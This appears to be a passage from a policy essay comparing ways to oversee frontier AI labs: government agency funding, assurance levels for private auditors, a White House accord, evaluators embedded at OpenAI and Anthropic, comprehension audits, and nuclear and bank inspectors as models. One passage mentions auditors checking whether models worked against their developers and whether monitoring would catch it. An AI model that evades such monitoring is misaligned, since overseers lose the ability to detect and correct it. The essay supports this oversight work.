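Fist and colleagues recommend giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, and IFP had earlier proposed a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. The $84 million is nearly twice what OTA cost in today's money, but small next to what companies plan to spend. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or about $200 million a year each, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Cost is therefore a weak objection to a budget of this size. Hiring is a stronger one, since $84 million divided by 184 people is about $457,000 each, which has to cover computing power and offices as well as pay.

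Some of these staff would work inside the labs, where they could learn about major research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk. CAISI would also have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet, and could sign contracts with labs, for instance to subsidise computing power for their safety teams. But an agency that pays for a lab's safety work has some reason to report that the work is going well, and a direct line to the White House makes it harder to persuade the party out of power that the agency is neutral.

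### Auditors inside the labs

Private auditors could do some of this work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check labs' safety and security claims using non-public information, such as training processes, records of how a company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, which they recommend as the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors spend months on the work, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. No current audit can therefore assure a legislator that a lab has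 hidden nothing important.

To prevent leaks, only a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and possibly a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version. Because findings can become misleading within days or weeks, the report would state the conditions under which each one holds, and a finding would lapse when its conditions changed.

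Many of the paper's contributors work at organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business from such a system. But they also propose controls on auditors, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms, and a body to supervise the auditors. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's auditor approved its misleading accounts.

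Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Automated research is not one of them, but the audits would cover internal deployment, so auditors would presumably check how a lab supervises its research agents. They might not report a sharp acceleration in research that had caused no harm.

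### The White House accord

On September 29 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company committed to internal controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board would receive the auditor's reports and ensure that the company fixed any problems.

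The accord covers models before release, which is an advantage over release tests. But the areas it lists for monitoring are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking, not automated AI research. It also does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The accord does not require the findings to be sent to Congress, though the signers accepted that it "may make sense to codify" the steps in law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

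The accord was still a change of direction. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted the groups best able to do such reviews because of those groups' ties to effective altruism. In early December the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

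### The first embedded auditors

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16 the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch it.

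Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

These terms give the assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards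 for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were really dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but colleagues who believe them will probably tell an auditor less.

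Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, which will have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter cited by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. These groups are more independent but small, and a few dozen qualified people cannot watch every lab at once.

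### Testing whether staff understand the work

A lab can have all the right procedures even if nobody there understands what its AI has built. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but those audits check management processes, not whether staff understand the AI's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes examining the staff on that understanding.

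Auditors working inside a lab would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how the lab trains its models, and study the code and records without telling the staff responsible. They would then call those staff to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at short notice so that they could not cram. As in a thesis defence, the staff would have to explain the design, how the software behaves and why they made their decisions. They could not use AI help, and at least one of them would have to know the answer for every important aspect. They would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can.

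If the team failed, the lab would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work, even for internal use, until the team had closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the lab would have to roll back earlier releases. Staff could appeal, but the pause would stay in force during the appeal. The lab could automate as fast as its staff could keep up.

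Auditors could detect a widespread problem with a fairly small sample. If a share f of all research projects would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits in three months give a 99% chance of finding a failure. At a rate of 5%, the same 17 audits would miss the problem 42% of the time, and auditors would need 90 audits to reach 99%. They could improve their chances by also picking work that looks suspicious.

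Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot with 22 audits. With four lab staff in each 90-minute meeting, the meetings would take 132 staff hours (22 × 4 × 1.5). Reading the reports would bring the lab's total to about 150 hours, not counting the work of giving auditors access. That is very little time for a company with thousands of researchers. Pauses would be a larger burden on a lab, but the pilot would not impose them. The auditors would need about 1,000 hours, or two experts working full time for three months, and the same technical skill as the people they examine.

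Bodkin and colleagues analysed code submissions from 224 organisations with public AI projects to show that human attention is declining. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on code with no detected AI use. Regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, so some of the decline may reflect longer and more routine submissions. Labs may also review their own code differently from these public projects.

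The most serious doubt is whether a lab racing its competitors would accept the pauses. It could press auditors to pass weak answers, or argue that AI can review AI's work better than people can. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be safe enough to replace human understanding. They want audits to become mandatory eventually, with auditors the lab does not choose. No lab has tried the method yet. If a pilot found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood everything or the questions were too easy.

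### If-then pacing

Comprehension audits would slow research only when people failed to understand it. The pacing plan from Fist and colleagues responds to danger instead. A lab that crossed a preset threshold would get incentives to move chips and staff to safety work, defences against misuse, or products for customers.

The rule is meant to prevent, for example, jumps in hacking ability like the one from Anthropic's Mythos model happening every week or even every day. It should appeal to people who doubt that an explosion is coming, because if they are right, no lab will ever cross the threshold.

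Choosing the thresholds is the difficult part, and Fist and colleagues leave it to later analysis. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it, because a precise line may miss what people fear. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends starting with rough commitments and revising them often. Frequent revision is easier for a company than for Congress, which would probably have to let an agency adjust the thresholds.

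Chan and colleagues write that governments could go further by limiting how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period, making continued development depend on good monitoring, or preparing to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow every company except a favourite. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without disclosing its reasons, rivals and legislators could not judge whether the order was fair. If governments published the thresholds for using these powers in advance and applied them to every lab, favouritism would be easier to spot, though officials could still choose which lab to inspect first.

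### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Chan and colleagues point to two American regulators as models for placing independent examiners inside labs: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They can go almost anywhere in the plant without an escort. They check the control room, watch safety tests and read the plant's records of equipment problems. Serious findings lead to more inspections, and the NRC can order a reactor to shut down. Plant owners pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget, but they do not choose their inspectors. Most inspection reports are public, so a member of Congress can read them.

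Inspectors who work beside the same people for years may start to see problems the way those people do, so the NRC has limited each posting to seven years. Rotation does not prevent every oversight failure. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had resident inspectors, but in 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. NRC managers had let the owner delay a shutdown for inspection by about six weeks, and the agency's inspector general later concluded that they did so largely to save the company money.

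The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks all year. They can demand any record, order managers to fix problems and fine the bank. Their findings are confidential, which makes it easier for banks to be frank but leaves the public unaware of problems until something fails. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades made in London while dozens of OCC examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data out of its reports and that the OCC had not followed up on warning signs.

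Bank regulators have also used something like pacing. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its controls, after employees had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The limit lasted until 2025. A similar limit on one lab's research could work the same way, but even within seven months, rivals could gain a lead that the lab would never close.

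| Arrangement | Who looks inside | How often | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | CAISI, at companies that agree | No schedule in the sponsors' summary | No penalty in the sponsors' summary |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | No date for finishing | A report to the company's board |
| Comprehension audits | Embedded auditors | For example, 17 a quarter | A pause on releases that depend on the work |
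| Nuclear plants | NRC resident inspectors | Daily | Public findings, more inspections, a shutdown order |
| Large national banks | OCC examiners | All year | Confidential findings, fines, orders to fix problems |

The biggest difference is legal power. METR and Apollo need an invitation to inspect, unlike nuclear inspectors and bank examiners. Congress could remove that difference, but others would remain.

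Nuclear inspectors check a plant against written limits based on well-understood physics. Bodkin and colleagues point out that nobody understands AI models nearly as well, so inspectors would have less to check them against. Banks are a closer comparison, because their products change and examiners judge the quality of management and controls. But when American bank regulators revised their guidance on financial models in 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI because it was too new and changing too fast.

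Inspectors can also find a problem and still fail to prevent the harm. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings against it, and customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. During an intelligence explosion, an auditor's finding could go out of date almost as quickly. The auditor would need the power to pause work immediately, as in a comprehension audit, rather than set a deadline months away.

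The small number of labs also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. An AI auditor who offends one lab may lose a large share of possible employers, whereas a bank examiner who offends one bank can find work at many others. Federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they examined. A similar rule for AI would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also shrink the already small pool of auditors, since many people with the right skills have worked at a lab or hope to.

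The NRC's public reports are a more useful precedent for legislators than the OCC's system. Congress could require embedded auditors to report publicly on whether a lab's staff still control its research and how much of that research AI does, while keeping training methods confidential. The OCC's system would protect the labs' secrets better, but most members of Congress would learn about a problem only after it had caused harm.
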